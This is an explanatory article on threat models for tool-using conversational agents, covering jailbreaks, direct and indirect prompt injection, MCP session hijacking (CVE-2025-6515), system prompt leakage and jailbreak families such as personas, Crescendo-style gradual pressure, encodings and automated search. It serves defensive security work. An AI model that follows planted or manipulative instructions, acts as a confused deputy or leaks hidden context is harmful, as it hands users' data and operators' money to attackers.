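# Threat models for conversational agents: prompt hijacking, impersonation and jailbreaks

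## What is a conversational agent made of, and what does a threat model say about it?

A conversational agent is a chatbot or AI assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language and often acts on them through other software, for instance by searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. It is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. The agent's operator is the organisation that deploys it and writes its standing instructions.

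In a jailbreak, a user talks the model out of its rules. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. In prompt hijacking, an attacker takes over someone else's ongoing conversation and feeds messages into it. In impersonation, an attacker poses as another customer or as the system itself. These attacks target different parts of the agent, so improving the model protects against only some of them.

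The language model is one of many parts of a conversational agent. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as a set of software components that use a language model, including a user interface, databases and modules that process input and output. Such a system has the weaknesses of ordinary software and some that come from the model.

### One request, from message to reply

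An online shop might use a service agent that reads customers' emails and chat messages, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies. This type of agent is common, and *Agentic AI* (2025), from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists returns processing among its examples.

A customer signs in to a shop's website and asks for a refund because her kettle arrived cracked. Her message goes first to the application, which is ordinary software that can identify her account. The application then assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads at one step. Here it contains the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, perhaps with a rule that refunds end thirty days after delivery), a list of available tools with descriptions, the conversation so far, and her new message. The application may also look up a page of the returns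 policy and add it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

Each piece of text carries a role, a label for where it is said to come from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain what the usual roles should mean to the model. "User" marks outside text that needs a response and may be hostile. "Assistant" marks the model's own earlier output, and "tool" marks outside content that the model should use as information and never obey. The roles are also ranked, with the system prompt above the user's messages and tool results at the bottom.

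The order details are missing from the context window, so the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (order lookup) and supplies the order number. The model has no direct access to the database. The software around it reads the request, decides whether to carry it out, and adds the result to the context window under the tool role. The application then runs the model again on the longer text, and the model outputs a call to the refund tool. The application can pause for staff approval before any money moves. A third run produces the reply to the customer.

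So handling one complaint about a kettle took three runs of the model and two actions in the outside world. The application could have refused either action, regardless of the model's output.

Email follows the same loop, except that the sender has not signed in. Anyone who knows the shop's address can send a message, and the application will copy its text into the context window along with everything else.

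### Sessions, access tokens and memory

A session is the series of exchanges that a server treats as belonging to one client or user. Web requests arrive one at a time, so the server needs some way to recognise which ones come from the same person. Usually the browser sends an identifier with every request, and a poorly secured server will accept that identifier from anyone who presents it. The model plays no part in identifying the user and receives whatever messages the server assigns to the session.

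An access token is a credential, a string of characters that a program presents to a service to prove what it is allowed to do. (The tokens in which a language model processes text are different: they are words or fragments of words.) The shop's agent needs credentials for the order database, the payment system and the mail server, and the operator has to choose whose authority they carry. A token tied to the signed-in customer gives access only to her orders, while the agent's own token may give access to everyone's. OWASP groups credentials that belong to the agent under "non-human identities" and warns that they may lack the oversight that comes with a user's session.

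An agent's memory is stored text. A deployed model does not usually retain one conversation for the next, so the application saves notes and puts them back into the context window later. OWASP distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for a session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. With long-term memory, a sentence written in March can affect a refund in June. If the store mixes material from several customers, that sentence can affect another customer's refund. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) calls such a shared store a "persistent world" and treats it as a way for one user to influence the answers that others get.

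### How the tools connect

The shop may have written its own order lookup tool, but its parcel tracking tool comes from a courier and its payment tool from a bank. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting a model to such tools. It divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains or calls the model. It creates a separate client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer the tools. By design, the full conversation should stay with the host, and servers should not have access to one another.

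A tool call under MCP follows the loop above. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, the server returns a result and the client passes it to the model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them without a person choosing each one. It also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but a shop that wants to issue refunds overnight may well ignore this.

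Tools on separate servers can still cause harm in combination. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) point out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. For example, reading an inbox, looking up an address and sending an email each look harmless, but an agent that can do all three in one session can mail a customer's address to a stranger.

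MCP used to have its own sessions. In the November 2025 version, a server could issue a session identifier that every later request had to include. The 28 July 2026 version removed it, and each request is now self-contained, with its own version and client details, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One reason Alexander (2026) gave in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* was that sessions still had no consistent meaning across clients after more than a year.

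A server that needs to remember something now issues a handle. In the example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its identifier, which the model passes back when it adds an item. Such an identifier used to sit in a header, out of the model's view, but is now part of the text the model reads. Possession of a handle still doesn't prove who is making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating it as authentication and advises them to tie each handle to a user identity taken from a verified access token. It also forbids servers from accepting access tokens issued for another service.

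### One sequence of tokens

The application can track where each piece of text came from until it assembles the context window. The operator wrote the refund rule, a signed-in customer wrote the complaint, and an unknown sender wrote the email. The application then joins these texts into one sequence of tokens, where only labels inside the sequence indicate to the model which text came from which source.

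Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types database commands into a web page field meant for something like a surname, and a badly written site passes them on as commands. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the surname as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model offers no equivalent. He writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a continuation from all the text before it, and any part of that text can influence the result.

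Role labels have an effect. Developers train models to give the system prompt more weight than a web page, and when Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, most of the models they tested ignored it nearly every time. But this is a learned tendency that nothing in the input format enforces. Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. Their explanation is that a model infers the source of a passage largely from how it sounds, which the attacker controls.

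David C thinks there is a good chance that this weakness will never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection has been. The forecast is based on how current models work, and a new architecture could prove it wrong. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) draws a comparison with the telephone network, where a redesign fixed a similar weakness. Telephone lines once carried control signals and voices together, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Giving the signals their own channel solved the problem and became standard in the 1980s, but language models have had no such redesign.

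So for now, an operator has to plan for the model's next tool call being one that an attacker may have wanted. Brauchler recommends treating the model as a potential threat actor and denying it anything that one would deny to the people whose text it reads. David C cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. Under that rule, the shop's agent should not have access to the refund tool while it reads an email from an unknown sender.

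### What a threat model states

A threat model describes what needs protecting, who might attack it, what that attacker can do, and where the system is exposed. Security engineers commonly build one around four questions from Adam Shostack, a specialist in the field. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words the first as "What are we working on?" The other three cover what can go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it did "a good job". The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "a good enough job", which is closer to practice because no team removes every threat.

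A team describes the system it is working on. Course material from the University of Wisconsin has students identify the system's users, active components, data and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is where data or requests pass between parties trusted to different degrees. The shop has one between the customer's browser and the application, and another between the inbox and the context window. A third, between the model's output and the tools, is easy to overlook because both sides belong to the shop.

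What can go wrong depends on assets and adversaries. An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or alteration would cause harm. For each adversary, the team building the threat model has to specify what access that person starts with and what they want. Checklists such as STRIDE, which lists six types of threat, help the team avoid overlooking any. The team also writes down its assumptions, which are the things it takes as true without preparing for the possibility that they are false. The shop might assume that its bank is sound and its staff are honest. If a clerk turns out to be a thief, everyone can see which part of the analysis failed.

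For each threat, the team then decides whether to remove it, make it less likely, limit the damage or accept it. David C adds an option that vendors seldom mention, which is not to use a language model, because a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for one. The team then tests whether its work was good enough and reviews it whenever the system changes, including when someone adds a new tool but leaves the model alone.

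The language model needs its own entry in this analysis, and Brauchler treats it as an asset, a control and a potential threat actor. It is an asset because it costs money to run and its context window may contain secrets. It can serve as a control, as when the system prompt forbids late refunds. An operator who forgets that the model is also a potential threat actor will rely on an instruction in the system prompt where a permission check is needed.

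### The shop's assets and its adversaries

The most obvious asset is the money the refund tool can pay out. Next are customers' names, addresses and order histories, along with the access tokens for those records. The shop's email address is also an asset because customers trust messages sent from it. The long-term memory is another, because a false note in it can distort later decisions.

Four adversaries cover most of the ground:

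| Adversary | Access at the start | Likely goal |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest customer | A real account and the chat window, with many chances to try | A refund that is not due, or a look at someone else's order |
| A stranger with an email address | Text in the inbox, and no account | Customer data sent outside, or a message in the shop's name |
| Someone on the network | A view of badly protected traffic, or a stolen identifier or token | Control of another person's session, or use of the agent's credentials |
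| A malicious tool supplier | Code that the shop runs or connects to, and the text that the tool returns | Data that passes through the tool, or influence over the other tools |

The dishonest customer needs no technical skill. ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* describes how someone manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell an SUV for one dollar. The shop's agent can do more than agree to a bad deal, because it has a tool to make payments.

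A stranger has less access than a customer but may still do more harm, because the operator does not expect instructions from strangers. David C gives the example of a job applicant who, without logging in to anything, hides text in a CV for a recruiter's screening model to read.

Encryption prevents much of what an attacker on the network could otherwise do, provided the shop uses it on every connection, including those between its own servers. But credentials can leak in other ways. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* include the theft of tokens from a client's storage and from logs, and a thief who has a token does not need to intercept any traffic.

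The tool supplier is the only one of the four whom the shop invited in. According to the protocol's security guidance, an MCP server that runs on the shop's own machine has the same privileges as the client unless somebody confines it. The supplier can also reach the agent through tool descriptions and tool results, since both are text that ends up in the context window.

### Three layers

Suppose the shop discovers that a refund for one customer's order went to someone else. This could have happened in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix.

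Perhaps an email contained wording that led the model to call the refund tool with the wrong payee. In that case, the failure lies in the text the model read. Better training might have prevented it, and so might withholding the refund tool while the model handled that email.

Another possibility is that a signed-in customer asked for a refund on an order that was not hers, and the application never compared the order with her account. The model handled an ordinary request normally. The failure was in identity and permission, the checks on who is asking and what that person may do, so a more capable model would have issued the refund too.

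In the third case, an attacker obtained the identifier of a session in which a customer was discussing her refund, and used it to send a message with new bank details. The model interpreted the message correctly, and the order did belong to the account. The fault was in the connection between components, which delivered the attacker's message as though the customer had sent it. Checking the wording would not reliably have caught this, since customers do change their bank details.

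Many incidents involve more than one layer. OWASP describes an agent that can run database queries with higher privileges than its user has, and that does not check the user's credentials. An attacker persuades the agent to run a query the attacker could not run directly. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for a person who lacks that authority. The attacker persuaded the agent through text, but this led to a breach only because the permission check was missing. The operator can add that check today in ordinary code, even if the model can still be persuaded.

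## How do jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt hijacking differ?

An attacker could get the same refund from the shop by arguing with the agent in the chat window, planting an email or stealing a session. Distinguishing these attacks by name is useful mainly when it helps the shop choose the right fix.

A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to break rules set by its developer or operator. The developer's rules mostly concern content, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, while the operator's rules concern the business, such as a thirty-day limit on refunds. In both cases, the user attacks through the operator's interface, and the model's training to follow the rules fails. A customer who gets a refund by lying about a cracked kettle has committed ordinary fraud rather than a jailbreak, because the agent followed its rules when it refunded her.

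Prompt injection means placing an attacker's instructions in text that the model will read. In direct injection, the instructions are in the user's input. In indirect injection, they are in something the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim.

In prompt hijacking, an attacker takes over an agent's session, as in the case of the refund with new bank details. The attacker chooses the messages, and the model may handle each one correctly.

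| Attack | Who attacks | Channel | Whose rules or interests suffer | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The user's own messages | The developer's content rules or the operator's business rules | The model's training to keep to those rules |
| Direct prompt injection | The user, or someone with the user's access | The user's own messages | The operator's instructions | The model's ranking of the system prompt above user text |
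| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, often without an account | Emails, web pages, documents, tool results | The user and the operator | The model's separation of information from instructions |
| Prompt hijacking | Someone who has obtained another client's session identifier | The connection between client and server | The user whose session it is | Session handling, outside the model |

A jailbreak and a direct injection can be the same message. A customer who talks the agent past the thirty-day limit has typed instructions that override the system prompt and made the model break an operator's rule. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can use the same hand-written tricks in a chat message or in a web page. To classify an attack, a reviewer therefore needs to know how the text arrived and who sent it, as well as what it says.

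### Where the names came from

The term "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions from one's own device. The comparison fits a person who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden for their own use, but less well when the chatbot has access to other people's data.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in a September 2022 blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, had just shown that text given to a model for translation could make it follow instructions in the text instead of translating it. Willison took the name from SQL injection because in both cases a program combines its own trusted commands with untrusted text. In those early examples, the attacker was the user, and the result usually appeared on the user's own screen.

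Once models began to fetch web pages and read email, attackers no longer needed to use the application themselves. They could leave text where someone else's assistant would find it, which made that assistant's user a possible victim. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) described this attack and called it indirect prompt injection.

"Prompt hijacking", as the table uses it, is a much newer term. The software security company JFrog introduced it in October 2025, in *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025), for a flaw in one implementation of MCP that let an attacker learn other clients' session identifiers. JFrog chose the name to indicate that the attack targets the session and leaves the model untouched.

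But "hijacking" already had other uses. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro used "goal hijacking" for a direct injection that replaces the model's task. Ying and colleagues write that an indirect injection aims to "hijack" the agent's decisions about tools. Even JFrog mislabels its own session attack as a "Prompt Injection attack" in a picture caption. Anyone who finds "hijacking" in an incident report should therefore check whether somebody took over a session, because new session identifiers won't help if nobody did.

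### The agent as a function

*AgentVisor* proposes a defence for agents with tools, and before doing so it defines direct and indirect injection formally. Ying and colleagues treat the agent as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that takes three inputs at step $t$ and returns a tool call:

$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, C_t)$$

Here $I_{\text{sys}}$ is the system instruction, $I_u$ is the user's query, and $C_t$ is context retrieved from outside, such as an email or a web page. The output $T_t$ is empty if the agent calls no tool. Otherwise, it is a pair $(f, \mathbf{args})$ of a function name and its arguments. When the shop's agent refunds a kettle, $f$ is the refund tool, and the arguments might be an order number, an amount and a payee.

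The attacker cannot change the agent, the system instruction or the tools. They can only add text, written $\delta$, to one of the other inputs. In a direct injection they add it to the query:

$$I_u^{\text{adv}} = I_u \oplus \delta_{\text{dir}}, \qquad C_t = \emptyset$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for the act of adding the attacker's text to an otherwise harmless input, and the empty $C_t$ means that the attack needs no outside content. In an indirect injection the user's query stays honest, and the attacker's text goes into the retrieved context:

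$$C_t^{\text{adv}} = C_t \oplus \delta_{\text{ind}}$$

In both cases the attacker wants an unauthorised tool call, one that the operator's instructions and the user's honest request were not meant to produce. The call may use the wrong tool, or the right tool with a changed argument, as when the shop's agent refunds the correct order to a stranger's account.

For tasks that take several steps, the paper adds a history $H_{t-1}$ of earlier tool calls and their results:

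$$T_t = \mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, H_{t-1}, C_t)$$

An email that the agent read at the first step can remain in its history and lead to a harmful call only at the fourth. Someone investigating the incident from a log that keeps just the last exchange would see the refund but not the text that led to it.

The definition is narrower than everyday usage. If a user persuades a model to write instructions for a weapon and no tool runs, then $T_t = \emptyset$ and no attack has succeeded under this definition, though many people would call it a serious jailbreak. The formulas also don't cover prompt hijacking, because $\mathcal{A}(I_{\text{sys}}, I_u, C_t)$ doesn't record who supplied $I_u$. A session thief can send a complete, ordinary request with no $\delta$ in it, and the function will return a sensible answer.

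The assumption that attackers cannot modify $I_{\text{sys}}$ also needs checking in each real system. Suppose the shop's software inserts the customer's display name into the system prompt so that the agent can greet her. Customers choose their own display names, so any customer can write into the text that the model is trained to give the highest priority.

### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

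OWASP's 2025 list entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August. According to Respan (2026), which sells testing tools for language models, the new edition classifies jailbreaking more specifically, as a subset of direct injection distinguished by the goal of making the model violate its safety protocols.

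OWASP defines prompt injection broadly, by its effect. Respan paraphrases the 2026 definition as any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The 2025 entry explicitly includes cases where users trigger unexpected behaviour by accident. Under this definition an injection needs no attacker, which suits a list of risks but is awkward for a threat model, where each threat is supposed to have an adversary.

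Respan reports that under the 2026 wording, direct injection now includes input from "someone with the user's access path". That would seem to cover an attacker who steals a customer's session and types manipulative instructions into it. The same attacker could instead type an ordinary refund request with new bank details, and the model would respond as designed. If the shop called both attacks direct injection, it would work on its prompts while the stolen session stayed open.

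In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), Willison defines jailbreaking as an attempt to get round the safety measures built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines untrusted text with its developer's trusted prompt. Someone using a model without such a prompt can jailbreak it but cannot carry out a prompt injection. Willison insists on the distinction because he had seen people dismiss prompt injection as unimportant after mistaking it for jailbreaking. A jailbreak typically results in an embarrassing screenshot, whereas the damage from a prompt injection depends on what the application can do.

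Sources also relate the terms in two other ways. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes jailbreaking as a technique that an injector may use to get past the safeguards that developers write into system prompts against injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats the two as stages of one attack. Prompt injection is the initial access, which gets the attacker's text into the model, and jailbreaking is the privilege escalation that follows, when the model goes beyond what it is supposed to do. The paper bases its seven stages on thirty-six studies and incidents. Its scheme suits an attack by email, in which the attacker's text must first reach the model and then overcome the model's training. It is less useful for describing an attack by a dishonest customer, who has access from the start.

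The choice affects what a security review finds. Suppose the shop follows OWASP and lists a single risk called prompt injection. The testers paste a few hundred known jailbreaks into the chat window, the model refuses nearly all of them, and the team marks the risk as under control, although nobody has tested the agent with instructions sent by email. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), a guide from a security training company, recommends that testers start by planting instructions in documents and tool responses and leave chat jailbreaks until last.

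Suppose instead that the shop separates the terms and assigns jailbreaks to the people who handle content and reputation. When a customer persuades the agent to exceed the refund limit, it looks like a jailbreak, so the report goes to them. They search the conversation for offensive material and find none, because it was a polite exchange about a kettle. Outsiders who report flaws face a similar problem. HackerDNA says many bug bounty programmes, which pay people for such reports, still exclude model behaviour or accept prompt injection only with proof that it affected a connected system.

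Merging the terms makes sense for a filter that reads incoming text. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a model that the software company ServiceNow trained to flag dangerous input and output. The model labels both injections and jailbreaks "adversarial" and separately classifies whether the content is harmful. A plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but contains no trick, so it isn't adversarial, while an attempt to override instructions for a trivial purpose is adversarial even though its content is harmless. About 21,000 of the roughly 93,000 adversarial examples in the training data had harmless content. An argument over a kettle refund belongs in this group, and a filter that checks only for dangerous subjects would let it through.

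Willison's separation is the safer default for a review, except that a user's attack on an agent with tools should count as a security problem, whatever the attack is called. OWASP's own 2025 text supports treating the two problems separately, because it gives them different remedies. It says that application developers can mitigate injection through system prompts and input handling, while preventing jailbreaks takes continued changes to the model's training. The shop can handle prompts and inputs itself, but it depends on the model's developer for changes to training.

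### Why safety training leaves gaps

The best-known account of why jailbreaks work is *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt studied GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and other models of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, so the specific attacks in the paper are outdated, but the two causes it proposed still help explain newer attacks.

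The first cause of jailbreaks is a conflict between training objectives. A developer trains a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker looks for a request where refusing would mean disobeying an apparently innocent instruction or producing improbable text. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, and the model has had far more training in producing likely continuations than in refusing.

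The other cause is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of training does. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation. A large model learns from its training text to read rare languages, old spellings and computer encodings, but the examples that train it to refuse are mostly in ordinary language. It may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it. A weaker model might be safe from such a request because it couldn't read it.

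The researchers used these two ideas to design new attacks, which worked on the models they tested. This is decent evidence that the ideas describe something real, though it doesn't show what happens inside the network. They concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, and that safety measures have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

An operator's rules are probably less well protected than the developer's. A developer can train a model on thousands of examples of refusing to help with weapons, but nobody has trained it on this shop's thirty-day limit. That rule relies on the model's general tendency to follow system prompts and on the sentence or two the shop wrote about it.

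### The main families of jailbreak

In a persona attack, the user asks the model to play a character who isn't bound by the model's rules, or sets up a story in which breaking them is part of the plot. Playing a role is a legitimate task that models learn to do well, so this is a case of competing objectives. Developers now train against the famous personas, so an old one copied from the internet may not work. The approach persists because users can keep inventing new characters.

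Gradual pressure spreads the attack over many messages. The user begins with something harmless and asks for slightly more each time, often building on the model's last answer. The model's earlier replies stay in the context window and make the next step look like a continuation of work already under way. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described an attack of this type in 2024 and called it Crescendo. Because no single message looks alarming, filters that examine one message at a time can miss the attack, and *AprielGuard* gives this as a reason to train on whole conversations. An operator who limits the length of a conversation, or starts a fresh context for each new order, leaves the attacker fewer messages to build on.

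Encodings work because safety training covers fewer forms of text than the model can understand. The attacker rewrites a request in another alphabet, a cipher, a little-used language or deliberate misspellings, and relies on the model to recover the meaning. Some encodings also deceive human reviewers. HackerDNA describes invisible Unicode characters that carry instructions to the model while the page looks clean to the person checking it. Software can strip out these characters before the model reads the text. Rewritten requests are harder to filter out because customers also misspell words and write in many languages.

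Attackers can also search for attacks automatically instead of writing them by hand. One method uses the model's internal calculations, or an approximation of them, to find strings of tokens that make compliance more likely, and these can look like gibberish. Ying and colleagues consider such methods resource-intensive and say they often transfer poorly from one injection setting to another, so they test with hand-written attacks. In another method, a second language model writes an attempt, reads the refusal and tries again, which requires no access to the target's internals. Respan sells a similar testing service that profiles an agent's refusals, then escalates with gradual pressure and automated search. An attacker can automate the same loop, so the shop shouldn't assume that only a patient expert will get through.

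Attackers combine these methods freely, and any list of attack types is out of date once someone invents a new one. The possible consequences of a successful attack matter more to the shop than its type.

### When a broken rule becomes a breach

In December 2023, Chris Bakke manipulated a chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, into accepting his offer of one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The chatbot ran on an OpenAI model. Before making the offer, Bakke got it to agree with anything a customer said and to present its answers as binding. He posted the exchange online, other people tried to manipulate the chatbot too, and the dealership withdrew it without selling anyone a car for a dollar.

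The model failed completely, but the dealership lost no cars because the chatbot had no way to transfer one. HackerDNA says chat jailbreaks in general make "the best screenshots and the least valuable findings".

A chatbot's words alone can cost its operator money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer who had asked its chatbot an honest question about bereavement fares and relied on the incorrect answer. A court would presumably take a different view of someone who had manipulated a chatbot into making a one-dollar offer, but an operator that plans to disown its agent's promises is taking a legal risk.

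A jailbreak becomes a security breach when it gives the user something their own account does not entitle them to. The shop's agent can recite a rude poem without causing a breach, but looking up a neighbour's address for the user is a breach, whether the user needed an elaborate persona or simply asked. An agent that looks up the address has become a confused deputy. In HackerDNA's experience testing live systems, the most common problem is a tool connected to an account with far more access than the feature needs.

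A breach can also happen without a tool call. Suppose the shop's staff read conversations in a web dashboard that renders the agent's replies as HTML. If a customer gets the agent to include a malicious script in a reply, that script may run in a clerk's browser. The fix is to convert replies to a harmless form before displaying them, as web developers have long done with text from users.

How well a rule holds depends heavily on where the operator puts it. Suppose the shop wants staff to approve any refund above 100 dollars. If that limit exists only in the system prompt, it is one sentence among many that the model reads. The model will probably follow it with nearly every customer, but a dishonest customer can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. When the model then issues a call for a 400-dollar refund, the payment software has no check that would block it.

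If the limit is in the refund function, the ordinary code that carries out the call, the customer can still talk the model into promising 400 dollars and issuing the call. Because 400 dollars exceeds the 100-dollar limit, the function sends the request to a member of staff. The customer is disappointed, and the transcript is embarrassing for the shop.

The code has to get its facts from a source other than the model. If the refund function accepts a delivery date from the model, a customer who can get the model to ignore a rule can also get it to supply a false date. The function should take the order number and look up the date, the price and the account owner itself. It should also add up earlier refunds on the same order, or five 90-dollar refunds will each pass a 100-dollar limit. According to Respan's summary, the 2026 OWASP list gives the same general advice, which is to keep credentials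 and the power to change records in trusted code, and to use fixed rules to recheck the arguments of a sensitive call when it runs.

Some decisions, such as whether a loyal customer with a scratched kettle deserves a goodwill payment, require judgement and can't be reduced to such rules. Operators use language models partly because the models can handle these cases. The shop can let the model decide and limit losses from bad decisions by having code cap the payments, for instance at 20 dollars per customer per year.

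### What a stolen system prompt is worth

Attackers also use jailbreaks to obtain the system prompt. The prompt is in the context window, so the model can repeat, translate or summarise it. An instruction to keep it confidential helps only as far as the model follows that instruction. A user may not need the text at all. For example, they can work out a refund limit by requesting different amounts and seeing which are refused.

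OWASP used to list this risk as System Prompt Leakage. The 2026 edition renames it Hidden Context Exposure and, as Respan explains, extends it to everything the application gives the model without showing it to the user. That includes policy documents, the criteria for moving a case to the next stage, and tool schemas, which describe the available tools and their arguments.

The value of a leaked system prompt depends on what it contains. A thief gains nothing from an instruction to be polite and mention the spring sale, but can use a password to the payment system without going through the agent. Most prompts fall between these extremes. A tool schema reveals that a refund tool exists and which details it expects, so an attacker can write an email that asks for the right call. A dishonest customer who knows the approval limit can ask for 99 dollars to stay under it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM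 Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a security software company, explains that OWASP treats exposure as a way to make other attacks more effective. Its severity scale runs from informational to critical, where a leak can help an attacker run code on a server or extract data in bulk.

A prompt that someone claims to have extracted may not be genuine, because a language model asked for its instructions can invent plausible ones. The operator can compare the text with the original, but an outsider can only repeat the attempt in new conversations and see whether the same wording comes back.

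OWASP, quoted by Invicti, advises designing "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". The shop could ask what would go wrong if it published its system prompt on its home page. It would have to remove any password, but it could keep the refund limit as long as code also enforces it. Keeping the rest private is still reasonable because it slows an attacker somewhat, but no protection should depend on that secrecy.

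An attack that gets an agent to reveal its context can also expose the handles that MCP servers issue, which is another reason for a server to tie each handle to a verified user.

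## How can an attacker take over a session without fooling the model?

A server that provides tools may serve hundreds of agents at once, and it can use session identifiers to keep their requests apart. An attacker who learns one of those identifiers can send requests that the server treats as the victim's. The result then reaches the model from the right server, over the right connection and under the tool role, so little distinguishes it from a legitimate result.

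### A memory address as a session identifier

JFrog coined the term "prompt hijacking" for CVE-2025-6515, a flaw in oatpp-mcp. This is the MCP component of Oat++, an open-source framework for writing web applications in C++. JFrog found the flaw in the code for Server-Sent Events (SSE), an older way of carrying MCP over the web. Under SSE, the client opens a connection and keeps it open, and the server replies with a web address that contains the session identifier. The client sends its requests to that address and receives the answers over the open connection.

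The identifier therefore determines who receives an answer. If an attacker sends a request to the victim's address, the server delivers the answer to the victim, so the attacker can put material into the session but does not see the answer.

oatpp-mcp stored each session as an object in the server's memory and used the object's memory address as the session identifier. When a session ended, its address became free, and the server could give it to a later session. An attacker could open and close many sessions, keep a list of their identifiers, and wait for the server to assign one of them to a real client.

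Most clients offer some protection by accepting only messages with a number they expect. According to JFrog, these numbers are often simple counting numbers, so an attacker can send many messages with low numbers until one matches. JFrog advises client developers to use unpredictable numbers and to reject any message whose number doesn't match.

To demonstrate the attack, JFrog connected a Claude client to a test server that returned names of Python packages, which are bundles of reusable code. The user asked for an image-processing package while the attacker sent the server requests for a different package under previously used identifiers. Claude presented the attacker's package to the user and dropped the answer to the user's own request. A developer who installed that package would have run code chosen by the attacker.

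JFrog built the test server for the demonstration, which proves that the attack works but not that anyone has used it against a real service. The attacker also depended on what the server could return. A server that suggests software is a good target, while one that only converts currencies would be much less useful to an attacker.

The advisory, JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The attack works only if the server uses the SSE transport over HTTP and the attacker can reach it over the network. An MCP server that communicates with a client on the same machine through standard input and output is not exposed. The advisory does not limit which versions are affected and offers no mitigation, so an operator who depends on oatpp-mcp should either avoid the SSE transport or keep attackers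 from reaching the server over the network.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A good session identifier is a random number too large to guess. If it has $b$ random bits, it can take $2^b$ values. With $n$ live sessions, a single guess hits one of them with probability $n/2^b$, and with $g$ guesses the chance of at least one hit is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{n \times g}{2^b}$$

The approximation holds when the result is far below one. Suppose a service has 10,000 live sessions and an attacker makes a billion guesses, which would take about eleven and a half days at a thousand per second.

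| Random bits | Result of the formula | What the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 2,300 | Thousands of hits (above one, the result is an expected number of hits and no longer a probability) |
| 64 | About 5 in 10 million | Probably nothing, though a much larger attack might succeed |
| 128 | About 3 in $10^{26}$ | Nothing |

JFrog recommends at least 128 bits of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a value is. The oatpp-mcp code wrote the memory address as a 64-bit number, so judging it by length alone would put it in the middle row of the table.

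But the formula holds only if every value is equally likely and the attacker learns nothing from identifiers they have already seen. Address reuse violates both conditions. If the attacker has collected 1,000 addresses and the server gives one of them to the next client, the attacker needs at most 1,000 attempts to find it. That identifier has about 10 bits of unpredictability ($2^{10}$ is 1,024), regardless of its length.

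A poor random number generator causes the same problem. If its only input is the time of day in milliseconds, it can produce at most 86.4 million different identifiers in a day, even if each one is 128 bits long. A reviewer should therefore check how the server generates its identifiers as well as how long they are.

The calculation also does not account for theft. An attacker who copies an identifier from a log file will succeed on the first attempt, however many bits the identifier has.

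### Two ways to use a stolen identifier

The November 2025 Model Context Protocol guidance, which applies to the version that still had sessions, describes two attacks that start with a stolen or guessed session identifier.

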